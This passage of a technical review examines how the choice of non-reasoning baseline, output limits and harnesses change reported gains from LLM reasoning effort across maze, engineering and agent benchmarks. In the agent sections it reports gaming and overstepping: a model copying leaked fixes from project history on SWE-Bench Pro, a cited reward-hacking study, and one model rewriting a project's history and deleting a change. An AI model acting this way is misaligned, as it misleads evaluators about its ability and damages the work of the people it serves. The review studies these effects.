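For Qwen4-Max this gives 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 that Ariel and colleagues measured. An evaluator can therefore estimate how much leakage has shrunk a gain just by counting long answers. But the estimate failed on HotpotQA, a test where correct answers are often long names, so length is a poor sign of reasoning.

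Some models leak much more reasoning into their direct answers than others, so the baseline also changes which models seem to benefit most. In about one in five pairs of models, the model with the larger gain over the requested baseline had the smaller gain over the forced one. Ariel and colleagues also compared how much eight hybrid models gained from turning on the reasoning stage itself, and the order changed in 11 of 28 pairs. Seven of the eight were Qwen models, so this may not hold for other developers' models. Ariel and colleagues found that 16 of 20 published comparisons had left the direct answer unconstrained, so those papers' claims about which models benefit could depend on leakage.

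A forced baseline may exaggerate the gain from reasoning as much as a requested one understates it. Lei and colleagues compared the two methods on open-ended mathematics. A strict request lowered accuracy by about 15 points compared with switching reasoning off. Forcing, which they tried only on the Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, lowered it by 51 points, from 83.78% to 32.76%. Some of that loss reflects the value of the missing working, but some comes from the unfamiliar format. Models sometimes left the answer box empty, or wrote a wrong answer in it and corrected it afterwards, and Lei and colleagues scored only the first box.

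Multiple-choice questions suit forced answers better, because the answer is a single letter. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) closed the reasoning stage before the model had written anything in it and took the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability. Across three Qwen3 and two gpt-oss models, this baseline scored 30.8% to 42.3% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give 25%. With full reasoning, the same models scored 49.0% to 73.1%.

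Ballon and colleagues also tested whether the extra text helped regardless of its content. Replacing the reasoning with the same number of random tokens left scores close to the baseline, and using reasoning copied from a different question often lowered them. The gain therefore came mostly from what the models had worked out about the question.

This method gives a non-reasoning baseline even for gpt-oss, which has no off setting, because anyone with the weights can close the reasoning stage manually. It doesn't work for a model whose reasoning is always on and that accepts only ordinary requests. Agent tests add another difficulty because a model with reasoning off may take more steps instead of writing longer answers.

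### Is low effort the same reasoning cut short?

How to interpret a gain from low to high effort depends on whether the low setting produces the same reasoning but stops earlier, or produces a different kind of reasoning.

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, with 198 questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 from MMLU-Pro. They let each model finish a question at low or medium effort, then cut its high-effort reasoning on the same question to the same number of tokens. The model then chose an answer from each of the two pieces of reasoning. If lower effort were just high effort cut short, the two answers should be about equally accurate.

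Completed low- or medium-effort reasoning gave more accurate answers than high-effort reasoning stopped early, by 14.5 to 26.3 points across all eight combinations of model, test and effort level. Stopping a high-effort run early is therefore a poor way to imitate low effort. This is consistent with Su and colleagues' finding that capped runs did worse than direct answers.

But this doesn't mean that the model reasons better per token at low effort, because the low-effort run ended on its own, presumably once it had reached an answer, while the high-effort run was cut off at an arbitrary point. To separate reasoning quality from stopping point, Carlon and colleagues also stopped every run at 512 tokens. Lower effort was still more accurate, but mostly on questions where the lower-effort run had already finished and the high-effort run had not. Where both runs were unfinished, the difference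 in accuracy was small and never statistically distinguishable from zero.

Low-effort reasoning contained more digits and mathematical operators than high-effort reasoning, and fewer signs of trying another strategy. The texts differ from the start, and a classifier could identify the effort level from the first 64 tokens with an accuracy of 0.70. Low effort seems to take a more direct route and commit to an answer earlier, but it doesn't clearly make better progress along the way. High effort can still be more accurate if it has time to finish.

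Early commitment also affects confidence. In 20.9% to 36.0% of the completed lower-effort runs, the model gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000, compared with 0.2% to 11.7% of the interrupted high-effort runs. Lower effort could therefore look better when an evaluator scores answers but worse when the evaluator scores probabilities.

Carlon and colleagues tested prompts that ask for less reasoning, rather than effort settings, on Qwen3-14B. Prompts that announced a token limit and asked for concise reasoning shortened the reasoning by 12% to 17%, but the size of the limit hardly mattered. On GPQA Diamond, the median length was 3,741 tokens with an announced limit of 512 and 3,925 with a limit of 16,384. At the same cut-off point, accuracy was about the same with and without the prompt.

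An instruction to reason concisely and give an early usable answer had a larger effect. It raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%, and by 2.7 points in cases where neither run finished. This wording seems to have changed the reasoning itself as well as its length. None of these prompts turns reasoning off, so a run that uses one is still a reduced-reasoning baseline.

The same study shows that a small amount of reasoning can produce the gain from extended reasoning. It interrupted Qwen3-14B's reasoning at several points on MMLU-Pro and recorded the accuracy of its answers.

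| Reasoning allowed | Accuracy | Gain of full reasoning over this baseline (points) |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 50.4% | 26.4 |
| 512 tokens | 60.0% | 16.8 |
| 2,048 tokens | 70.8% | 6.0 |
| 8,192 tokens | 76.6% | 0.2 |
| Until the model finishes | 76.8% | – |

With a budget of 2,048 tokens, the model already gets about three quarters of the full gain from reasoning. Inspect sets the same budget when an evaluator asks for "minimal" reasoning on Gemini 2.5 or an older Claude model. Those models may follow a different curve, and harder questions need more reasoning, but on a test like this one, a comparison with a "minimal" baseline could miss most of the gain.

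## How much do reported benchmark gains depend on the baseline?

The choice of baseline can change a reported gain more than tenfold. On a maze-solving test, GPT-5.4 at medium effort scores 6 percentage points higher than at low effort and 79 points higher than with no reasoning. On other tests, reasoning adds almost nothing even when compared with no reasoning, and sometimes it lowers the score. These differences depend on the model, the questions, the scoring and the output limits.

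### Three settings on 100 mazes

Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, gave models pictures of mazes and asked for the shortest path from a player to a treasure. The test has a core set of 100 mazes and ten much larger ones. A model got credit for a maze only if it was right about whether the treasure was reachable, the length of the shortest path and every move. OpenAI's models ran at three effort levels on the same pictures. The table gives the number of core mazes solved, which is also the percentage.

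| Model | None | Low | Medium | Gain of medium over none | Gain of medium over low |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 92 | 96 | 81 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 85 | 91 | 79 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | 49 | 51 | 43 | 2 |

For all three models, more than 90% of the gain comes from raising effort from none to low. GPT-5 showed the same pattern on Artificial Analysis' index, where most of the gain came just below low effort. Chance could explain the small differences between low and medium, but not a difference of 73 mazes.

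The baseline here is also unusually clean. The prompt required only a short structured answer, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning set to none used about 90 tokens per maze, which leaves little room for working. The first step up from none would look smaller on open-ended mathematics, where Qwen3-8B and other models write out their working even with reasoning off.

GPT-5.4 used about 1,900 more tokens for each additional maze it solved when reasoning effort increased from none to low, and about 20,000 more when it increased from low to medium.

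### Why the first step is often the largest

A simple model explains the shape of these results. Suppose each question needs some minimum number of reasoning tokens, *n*, and a model that uses *b* tokens solves exactly the questions for which *n* is no larger than *b*. Then:

*S*(*b*) = share of questions with *n* ≤ *b*

The gain from one effort setting to a higher one is the share of questions that require more reasoning than the first setting supplies but no more than the second does. On this reading, 12 of the 100 mazes require no reasoning from GPT-5.4, 73 require some but no more than low effort supplies, 6 require medium effort, and 9 remain unsolved. An effort ladder, meaning a model's scores at every setting it offers, therefore depends on the mix of questions as much as on the model. A test with many moderately hard questions produces a large gain at the first step and little gain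 at higher settings.

The model leaves out cases where more reasoning turns a correct answer into a wrong one. For example, GPT-5.5 solved all 15 mazes in one group at low effort but only 13 at medium.

Maze solving fits this account fairly well. Rodríguez Salgado concludes that the models copy the picture into a text grid and then try paths one step at a time. A model that must answer immediately can't do this, and once a model has enough tokens to finish the search, extra tokens help little. The direct evidence comes from Claude models, whose reasoning was visible. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning, so the claim that they use the same method rests mainly on how their scores and token counts change.

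### Ceilings and the choice of score

When a model already answers nearly every question correctly in the baseline condition, reasoning can add little to its score. This ceiling effect can hide gains between some effort levels while leaving gains between others visible, as three groups of mazes from the core set show for GPT-5.5.

| Group | Mazes | None | Low | Medium |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
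| Empty or nearly empty | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Same layout in different visual styles | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Large and dense, with traps | 16 | 3 | 14 | 16 |

Reasoning gains nothing over any baseline on the nearly empty mazes. On the second group, it gains 100 points over no reasoning but nothing over low effort, which already reaches the maximum. Only the third group leaves room for medium effort to improve on low effort. The core set mixes all three groups, so a different mix would have given different gains. The eight nearly empty mazes account for two thirds of GPT-5.4's score without reasoning.

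The measured gain also depends on the scoring rule. If the only question had been whether the treasure was reachable, GPT-5.4 would have scored 71% with reasoning set to none and 95% with it set to medium, a gain of 24 points instead of 79. But 72 of the 100 mazes are reachable, so a program that always answered "reachable" would have scored 72%. The model's 71% is therefore no evidence that it could judge mazes without reasoning. Guessing raises the baseline on any yes-or-no or multiple-choice test, which shrinks the measured gain.

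### Flat results for Claude

Low-effort thinking did not consistently help the older Claude models in the maze study. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 still solved 4 mazes, Haiku 4.5 went from 2 to 3, and Sonnet 4.6 fell from 6 to 2. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 at low effort and 29 at medium, but Rodríguez Salgado did not run it without thinking.

These scores don't show that the models were bad at using reasoning, because the models often misread the picture. On one 8 by 8 maze, both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 saw a 10 by 10 grid, so they searched the wrong maze. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 solved 80 mazes when Rodríguez Salgado gave it the correct grid as text, compared with 2 from pictures. Opus 4.7 went from 31 mazes to 90.

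A model that can't read the question scores near zero with or without reasoning, so the measured gain from reasoning is also near zero (a floor effect). Measuring how much reasoning helps Claude on mazes it can read would require running the text version with thinking off, which the study did not do.

With thinking off, Opus 4.6 also produced far more visible working than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning set to none. It wrote about 910 tokens per maze, ten times as many as GPT-5.4, although both models were told to return only the structured answer. Even if Opus 4.6 had read the pictures correctly, its gain over that baseline would not have been comparable with GPT-5.4's.

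### Models that don't reason by default

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025, since updated with 2026 models) tests models on engineering problems such as finding the volume of a chemical reactor. Each of its 150 templates generates 15 problems with different numbers. Three of the eleven models returned no reasoning tokens at their vendors' default settings but could reason on request. GPT-5.4, which Gull and colleagues ran on a smaller set for reference, could also reason on request. They ran these four models at the default setting and at medium effort.

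In the table, the share of possible gain is:

share = *G* ÷ (100 − *S*(baseline))

It gives the fraction of the points lost in the baseline that reasoning recovered.

| Model | Problems | Default, no reasoning tokens | Medium effort | Gain (95% interval) | Share of possible gain |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2,250 | 85.2% | 96.9% | 11.8 (8.2 to 15.6) | 80% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2,250 | 87.2% | 94.2% | 7.0 (4.9 to 9.2) | 55% |
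| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2,250 | 87.8% | 91.7% | 3.8 (2.3 to 5.6) | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 450 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 4.6 (2.1 to 7.4) | 94% |

Measured by ordinary gain, GPT-5.4 mini benefits more than twice as much as GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 had only 4.9 points left to gain and gained nearly all of them, while GPT-5.4 mini gained 74% of the points available to it on the same 450 problems. Neither measure is correct in general. The share of available points gained corrects for the ceiling, but it becomes unstable when the baseline is close to 100%, because a few questions can then change it substantially.

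Every model was prompted to write out its formulas and solve the problem in numbered steps, so the baseline already included visible chain of thought. The gain from extended reasoning would probably be larger if the baseline models gave only their final answers.

Part of the benefit seems to be more careful arithmetic. Engineers who read a sample of the wrong answers at default settings classified most of GPT-5.4 mini's and Gemma's as calculation slips. Offering GPT-5.4 mini a Python interpreter instead of reasoning left its score almost unchanged, but the model used the interpreter on only 18% of the problems.

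Default settings also changed the ranking. GPT-5.4 mini came tenth of the eleven models when each ran at its vendor's default, and fifth when every model that could reason did so. A leaderboard that runs every model at its default would have compared GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning off to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on. OpenAI made medium effort the default for GPT-5.5, so the mismatch would have disappeared with that release, and readers might have mistaken the change of setting for an improvement in the model.

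### When reasoning adds little or does harm

Reasoning can lower a score even when the baseline is clean. *SyntaxBench* tested Qwen3.6-27B on whether each of 800 strings is a palindrome, and varied the number of worked examples in the prompt.

| Worked examples | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain (points) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | 91.9% | 95.5% | +3.6 |
| 1 | 89.9% | 81.9% | −8.0 |
| 4 | 95.2% | 88.6% | −6.6 |

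The loss with four examples is too large to be chance. Among the strings that only one mode got right, the non-reasoning mode got about 27 times as many as the reasoning mode. With reasoning on, the model erred mostly by failing to recognise palindromes. It recognised 77% of them, compared with 91% with reasoning off.

Whether reasoning raises or lowers the score depends on the prompt. Adding four worked examples raised the model's score when it answered directly and lowered it when it reasoned. With the best prompt for each mode, the model scores 95.5% with reasoning and 95.2% without, which is no real difference. An evaluator who uses the same prompt for both modes may therefore be measuring which mode the prompt suits.

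*SyntaxBench* suggests that reasoning interferes with answers the model could give immediately, but it did not test this explanation. It also notes that switching modes changes the formatting around the messages and the length of the output, so the result reflects everything that changes when a user switches modes, not just the reasoning text.

Other tasks in the same benchmark could not have shown a gain, including four on which Gemma4-31B was already near the maximum score. On a task that involves extracting the characters between two positions in a long document, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0% both with and without extended reasoning when given four examples in the prompt.

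*SyntaxBench* also has a mislabelled baseline. DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 99.8% on finding the longest string in a set, but 43.25% in a run labelled "non-thinking". That setting changed only how the software accounted for the reasoning, so the 57-point difference must come from something else, perhaps how the software handled the output.

Wang and colleagues tested 25 configurations on questions about images, which gives a better idea of how often reasoning adds little. The median gain was 6.4 points. Three configurations (Mimo-v2-Omni, Mimo-v2.5 and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B) gained less than one point. Each score has a margin of error of up to about 2 points, so these three gains and the smallest Qwen model's 2-point loss are hard to distinguish from zero.

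Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, two further models that Wang and colleagues used for a training experiment, did 0.5 and 1.8 points worse with reasoning. The non-reasoning runs used Alibaba's Instruct versions, so the reasoning runs may have used different weights.

These small gains are consistent with the maze results. Many questions about images depend on seeing something correctly, and a model that has misread a chart or overlooked an object may not recover by reasoning longer. The maze study found the same limit in Claude.

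### Output limits

A limit on output length mostly affects the reasoning condition, so it tends to make the gain from reasoning look smaller. In *ENGTRACE*, GLM-5.3 reasoned by default and could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem. It reached that limit without giving an answer on 99 of the 2,250 problems, and Gull and colleagues scored these as wrong. GLM-5.3 came seventh with 95.0%, but it would have come first if only the answers it finished had been counted.

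The unfinished answers also changed which problems seemed difficult for the model. GLM-5.3 scored 98.4% on easy problems and 86.5% on advanced ones, but the difference disappeared among the answers it completed. Without the count of empty answers, a reader would conclude that the model struggled with advanced engineering, when it had mostly run out of space to answer.

Leaving out unfinished answers isn't a fair correction either, since the model reaches the output limit mainly on the hardest problems. Counting them first as all wrong and then as all right gives a range. GLM-5.3 scored 95.0% with its 99 unfinished answers counted as wrong and would have scored 99.4% if all of them had been right, so its score with a higher limit should lie between those figures.

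The maze study had a lower limit of 8,192 tokens. GPT-5.5 at medium effort solved four of the ten largest mazes and ran out of tokens on two others. A higher limit could have raised its score to six at most, so the limit explains only some of the failures. The study did not test higher effort levels, where the same limit would probably have cut off more answers. Scores could then level off or fall at the highest effort levels even if longer reasoning was helping.

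### Comparing only low and high effort

*CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out hidden causes from their effects. A model sees seven pictures from inside an apparatus, such as a vehicle cabin with balloons and pendulums, and must name the controls someone operated outside at each of six steps. An answer counts as correct only if all six steps are right. Lin and colleagues ran two models at low and high effort on the same 200 questions.

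| Model | Low | High | Difference (points) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.5% | 74.0% | +14.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5% | 8.0% | −7.5 |

Both conditions include reasoning, so the last column gives the slope between two amounts of reasoning and not the effect of reasoning itself. The full gain has two parts:

*S*(high) − *S*(none) = [*S*(high) − *S*(low)] + [*S*(low) − *S*(none)]

*CaveBench* measures only the first bracket. The second could be much larger, as it was for the OpenAI models in the maze study.

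The second bracket can also reverse the conclusion. If Gemini 3.8 Flash solved none of the questions without reasoning, high effort would be 8 points better than no reasoning, even though it is 7.5 points worse than low effort. So the result is evidence that more effort can hurt this model on this task, but not that reasoning as a whole hurts it. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure the second bracket for GPT-6.1 Sol, because the model has no setting below low.

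Even the slope for Gemini is uncertain. Lin and colleagues suggest that extra effort leads a model to consider more details of the pictures and misinterpret some of them. However, they kept the initial output limit the same at both effort levels and used a second request to complete some answers. High effort may therefore have reached the limit more often, which could account for part of the fall in score. In the paper's main comparison, a separate run on the same questions, Gemini scored 21.5%, higher than at either low or high effort. Either some other setting suits it best or its score varies considerably from run to run.

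Lin and colleagues also report that the effect of effort varies with the type of apparatus. GPT-6.1 Sol rose from 40% to 100% on questions about driven pendulums and fell from 70% to 50% on questions about stress in a transparent material. Each figure comes from ten questions, so the fall of two answers is weak evidence of harm. The rise of six answers is more convincing, but it is one of the most striking results among 20 types of apparatus, and a few large changes would appear by chance.

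### Why rankings of gains across vendors mislead

Ranking models by reasoning gain requires a common baseline, which vendors' lowest settings don't provide. The maze study shows how much these settings can differ. The table compares each model's score at its lowest tested setting with its score at medium effort, if available.

| Model | Lowest setting tested | Tokens per maze at that setting | Mazes solved at that setting | Mazes solved at medium | Gain |
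| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 100 | 15 | 96 | 81 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 90 | 12 | 91 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Low | 4,090 | 31 | 29 | −2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Default | 7,310 | 79 | Not tested | Not available |

Opus 4.7 was already reasoning in its baseline, so the table misleadingly suggests that reasoning greatly improves OpenAI's models and does nothing for Anthropic's. If GPT-5.5 had also started at low effort, its gain would have been 4 points, and the difference between the two models' gains would have shrunk from 83 points to 6. The table shows no gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro because Rodríguez Salgado could not turn its reasoning off, but it probably depends on reasoning as much as the others.

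Using the same named effort level for every model would not fully solve the problem. Opus 4.7 at low effort used four times as many tokens per maze as GPT-5.5 at low effort, and twice as many as GPT-5.5 at medium effort. *TaxoBench* found similar differences between vendors at high effort.

Baselines with the same label can also differ. In Wang and colleagues' results, only GPT-5.5, GPT-5 Nano and Seed-2.1-Pro gained more than 13 points from reasoning. With reasoning off, all three narrated their reasoning in fewer than 9% of their answers. The 17 models that did so in more than a fifth of their answers gained at most 9 points. This would be expected if narrating raises the baseline and hides part of the gain, but it is only a correlation and there are exceptions. Seed-2.0-Pro, for example, narrated its reasoning in under 5% of its answers and still gained only 6 points.

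GPT-5 Nano gained 13.6 points over its "non-thinking" baseline, while Claude Opus 4.8 gained 6.6 points over a baseline with thinking off. GPT-5 Nano's baseline probably used minimal effort, the lowest GPT-5 setting, so it may have included some reasoning.

A weak baseline leaves more room to improve, so a large gain does not show that a model is good. GPT-5 Nano rose from 30.7% to 44.4% with reasoning, about twice the gain of Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 scored 61.1% without a reasoning stage, well above Nano's score with one.

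## What does the baseline measure when the model works as an agent?

When a model works as an agent, switching its reasoning off changes how it approaches the whole task. An agent without reasoning may take four times as many steps, and one at high effort may spend its extra steps looking up the answer. The gain in score therefore cannot be attributed to the reasoning text alone.

An agent is a model that works on a task over many turns by calling tools, such as a terminal, a browser or a database. The software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, runs each tool call and returns the result. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) describes a single turn formally. Let *x* be everything the model has seen so far (the task and all earlier reasoning, actions and results), *r* the new reasoning and *a* the next action:

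with reasoning: *x* → *r* → *a*

without reasoning: *x* → *a*

The harness then adds the action and its result to *x*. On a single question, the baseline and the reasoning condition start from the same input. In agent work, they share the same input only on the first turn, because after that each one sees the results of its own actions.

An agent with reasoning off can compensate by working through the problem in its messages, much as a model can write its reasoning into a single answer. It can also try something, read the error and try again. An agent with reasoning on may reason through a step instead of using a tool, sometimes with worse results. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which an agent did a calculation in its reasoning and gave a wrong answer, while the same agent without reasoning correctly used the code tool.

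Lowering effort can also make an agent less thorough. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, explains that effort affects how many files Claude reads, how much it checks and how far it goes before returning to the user. FutureSearch, which runs its own model evaluations, found that Claude Opus 4.6 at low effort effectively ignored instructions about how to do its research.

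### The same models on single questions and agent tasks

Sun and colleagues ran their eight models on four benchmarks, two made up of single questions and two of agent tasks. For each model and benchmark, they kept the tasks, prompts and harness fixed and changed only the reasoning setting. The single questions came from AIME 2026 (ten attempts at each problem) and GPQA Diamond (four attempts at each question). The agent tasks were the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, in which an agent changes the code of a real software project. They ran each agent task once per setting.

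The table gives the percentage solved by five of the seven models that had an off setting. The highest level tested was xhigh for the GPT models and max for the other two.

| Model | AIME, none | AIME, low | AIME, highest | Terminal-Bench, none | Terminal-Bench, low | Terminal-Bench, highest |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.3 | 75.7 | 96.7 | 39.3 | 49.4 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 | 74.2 |
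| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3 | 96.7 | 99.7 | 66.3 | 76.4 | 82.0 |
| Inkling | 25.7 | 77.7 | 94.3 | 42.7 | 31.5 | 37.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.0 | 96.3 | 95.3 | 65.2 | 56.2 | 69.7 |

Raising Terra's reasoning setting from none to low adds 82 points to its score on AIME but fewer than 5 on Terminal-Bench. A likely reason is that an agent in a terminal can use tools to test its ideas, which a model answering a mathematics problem in one response can't do. The two benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty, so the table can't show how much of the difference in gains comes from the tools.

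Inkling solved ten more Terminal-Bench tasks with no reasoning than at low effort, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved eight more. Some of the difference could be chance, since each task ran only once. Still, these results weaken the guess that a model whose reasoning can't be turned off would score no better without reasoning than at low effort.

Claude Sonnet 5 also scored higher on AIME in the "none" runs than in the "low" runs (79.7% against 72.3%). Sun and colleagues disabled thinking for the "none" runs and apparently left effort at its default of high, so moving from "none" to "low" probably changed both thinking and effort.

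### Steps and cost

Switching reasoning off can make an agent more expensive. On the tasks it solved at every reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 5.4 model calls at low and 21.5 at none, where it cost 4.58 times as much. Turning reasoning off eliminated the cost of reasoning tokens, but the cost of input rose from $0.0021 to $0.0258 per task.

The input bill grows faster than the number of calls because the harness sends the whole history again with every call. If the first prompt has *p* tokens, each turn adds *c* tokens and the agent makes *T* calls, then:

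total input = *Tp* + *cT*(*T* − 1) ÷ 2

Going from 5.4 to 21.5 calls multiplies the first term by 4 and the second by almost 19. Luna's input bill rose about 12-fold, which is between the two. The formula is only a rough guide because it ignores vendors' discounts for repeated input.

High effort can lengthen the work as well. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, its calls rose from 14.7 at low effort to 28.4 at xhigh, and its cost from $0.27 to $1.24. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest reasoning levels, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. More work can also do damage. On one task, GLM-5.2 at max effort rewrote a project's history and deleted a change that the grader needed to find, while its lower-effort run passed.

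*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) found that reasoning can make up for the tokens it uses by preventing failed searches. In the benchmark's basic version, higher effort raised the average number of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved from 3.40 to 5.00 out of five, while the output tokens per solved task hardly changed. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 5 used the most tokens per solved task at low effort (13,274), compared with 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high.

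### Step limits and harnesses

A limit on steps may lower the baseline, and so overstate the gain from reasoning, by stopping a non-reasoning agent from making up for missing reasoning with more attempts. It can also understate the gain by cutting off the reasoning run. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of computer use with a 20-step limit, Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 13.5% at low effort to 3.0% at high. It reached the limit in 91.9% of its failed rounds, which the paper attributes to repetitive reasoning loops. The result might have been different with a higher limit.

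Across ten models on *CLASHarness*, those that used more reasoning tokens per round tended to pass less often (a correlation of −0.70). But raising effort from low to high within each model improved five, left four unchanged and harmed only Gemini 3.5 Flash.

*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with thinking on and off on tasks whose rules limit the number of turns and tool calls, among other things. No model in either mode completed more than 20% of the tasks while obeying every restriction. Scores this low could hide a loss from switching reasoning off (a floor effect).

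The harness can also affect how much reasoning helps. Some harnesses keep the model's earlier reasoning in its context, and others remove it before the next turn. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2 consistently scored higher on agent benchmarks when its earlier reasoning stayed in context, especially in software engineering and long searches. A harness that removes this reasoning could make the gain from reasoning look smaller. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the harness may also set the reasoning controls itself.

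### When a benchmark flaw looks like a reasoning gain

SWE-Bench Pro uses problems that programmers have already fixed. In the original test environment, the project's history still contained the correct fix, so an agent that searched the history could copy it. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh effort.

In one case, Sol with reasoning effort set to none solved a task from its description in 15 calls, for $0.19. At xhigh, it did similar work, then found the fix in the history, replaced its own file with the official one and confirmed that the two matched. That run took 27 calls and cost $1.00. Both runs counted as solved.

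Sun and colleagues then removed the old history and limited network access to sites that distribute software packages. Sol's solve rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. The table shows how the correction changes the gain from each model's highest level, in percentage points calculated from the paper's scores.

| Model | Gain over low, original | Gain over low, corrected | Gain over none, original | Gain over none, corrected |
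| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45.5 | 9.1 | 31.8 | 15.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15.9 | 11.4 | 27.3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.9 | 0.0 | 11.4 | 15.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.0 | −6.8 | 20.5 | 0.0 |
| Inkling | 47.7 | 29.5 | 2.3 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.0 | 18.2 | 31.8 | 15.9 |

The gain over low shrank for all six models and for Kimi K3, which has no off setting. It disappeared for Sol. An evaluator using the original environment would have attributed 15.9 points to reasoning, though they seem to have come largely from copying. Sol's gain over none remained after the correction, so the conclusion about Sol still depends on the baseline.

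Each task is worth 2.3 points, so the individual figures are rough. The correction may remove a little too much, because it also stops agents from looking up ordinary documentation online. Sol still tried to find answers online on 68.2% of the tasks at xhigh, and the blocked attempts used up steps. The scoring counted any run that cost more than $5 as a failure, which could lower scores mainly at the higher levels.

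Jain found a similar pattern for Claude in a separate study, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, which tested models for the company behind the Cursor editor on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 11.7 points from low to max effort in the standard environment but 7.7 in a sealed one. The flaw may also affect other people's results. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes its own fix and warns that an official distributed version of the benchmark may still be vulnerable.

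### Tasks gained and lost

A model can fail tasks at a higher effort level that it solved at a lower one, even when its overall score rises. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh, gaining five and losing eight. All eight models lost at least one task between their lowest and highest effort levels.

Such losses would occur even if effort made no difference, because agents do not succeed every time. Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of solving a task at both settings. With one run at each, the chance that it passes at the lower setting and fails at the higher one is:

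*p* × (1 − *p*)

The opposite result is equally likely. On 20 tasks that a model solves half the time, chance alone would produce about five apparent losses and five apparent gains. Chance could easily produce Sol's eight losses and five gains.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their single runs can't separate real losses from chance. They also examined published results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 software tasks with four runs per setting, and counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Claude Sonnet 5 still gained seven tasks and lost 12 from high to xhigh reasoning. But they conclude that such reversals occur at rates comparable to chance, so they are weak evidence that more reasoning harms particular tasks.

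The losses still matter to a user who gets only one run. Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest reasoning level and retrying at the highest if an outside check finds that the first attempt failed. This gives the agent a second chance as well as more reasoning, so a fair baseline also needs two attempts. For Sol on DeepSWE, the results were:

| First attempt, then retry | Tasks solved | Mean cost per task |
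| :- | :- | :- |
| Low, then low | 59.6% | $1.69 |
| Low, then xhigh | 76.8% | $3.80 |
| Xhigh, then xhigh | 79.9% | $6.04 |

When both sides get two attempts, raising the retry's reasoning effort from low to xhigh adds 17.2 points. Raising the first attempt's effort as well adds only 3.1 more points and costs another $2.24 per task.

### Effort ladders for agents that always reason

*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati et al., 2026) tested models at several effort levels on 210 tasks at a simulated food delivery company. The agent searches a database of 235 tables, then acts on what it finds, for example by banning fraudulent accounts or filing a forecast. The grader scores each task out of 100, often by the effect the action would have in the simulation.

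| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high | Gain of highest level over low |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 | 26.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 | 18.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 | 32.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 | 24.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 19.5 | 28.2 | 30.7 | 36.8 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | Not offered | 7.9 |

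Low effort gave the GPT models nearly all of the benefit on the mazes, but on these long tasks much of the benefit comes at higher effort levels. Sonnet 5.5 makes most of its gains at effort levels above medium. The effort level also affects which model looks best. Opus 5.5 and Astra are about equal at low effort, but Opus is 7.7 points ahead at extra-high.

Reasoning can't be turned off in Opus 5.5, so its 26.9-point gain is over low effort only. GPT-6 Sol has a "none" setting, so Tomitsuka and colleagues could have measured the gain from none to low for that model, but the lowest setting they tested was low. They ran each task once per setting, and their confidence intervals cover the choice of tasks but not variation between runs. That omission matters little for Opus's 17-point gain from low to medium, but more for Gemini's small drop after medium.

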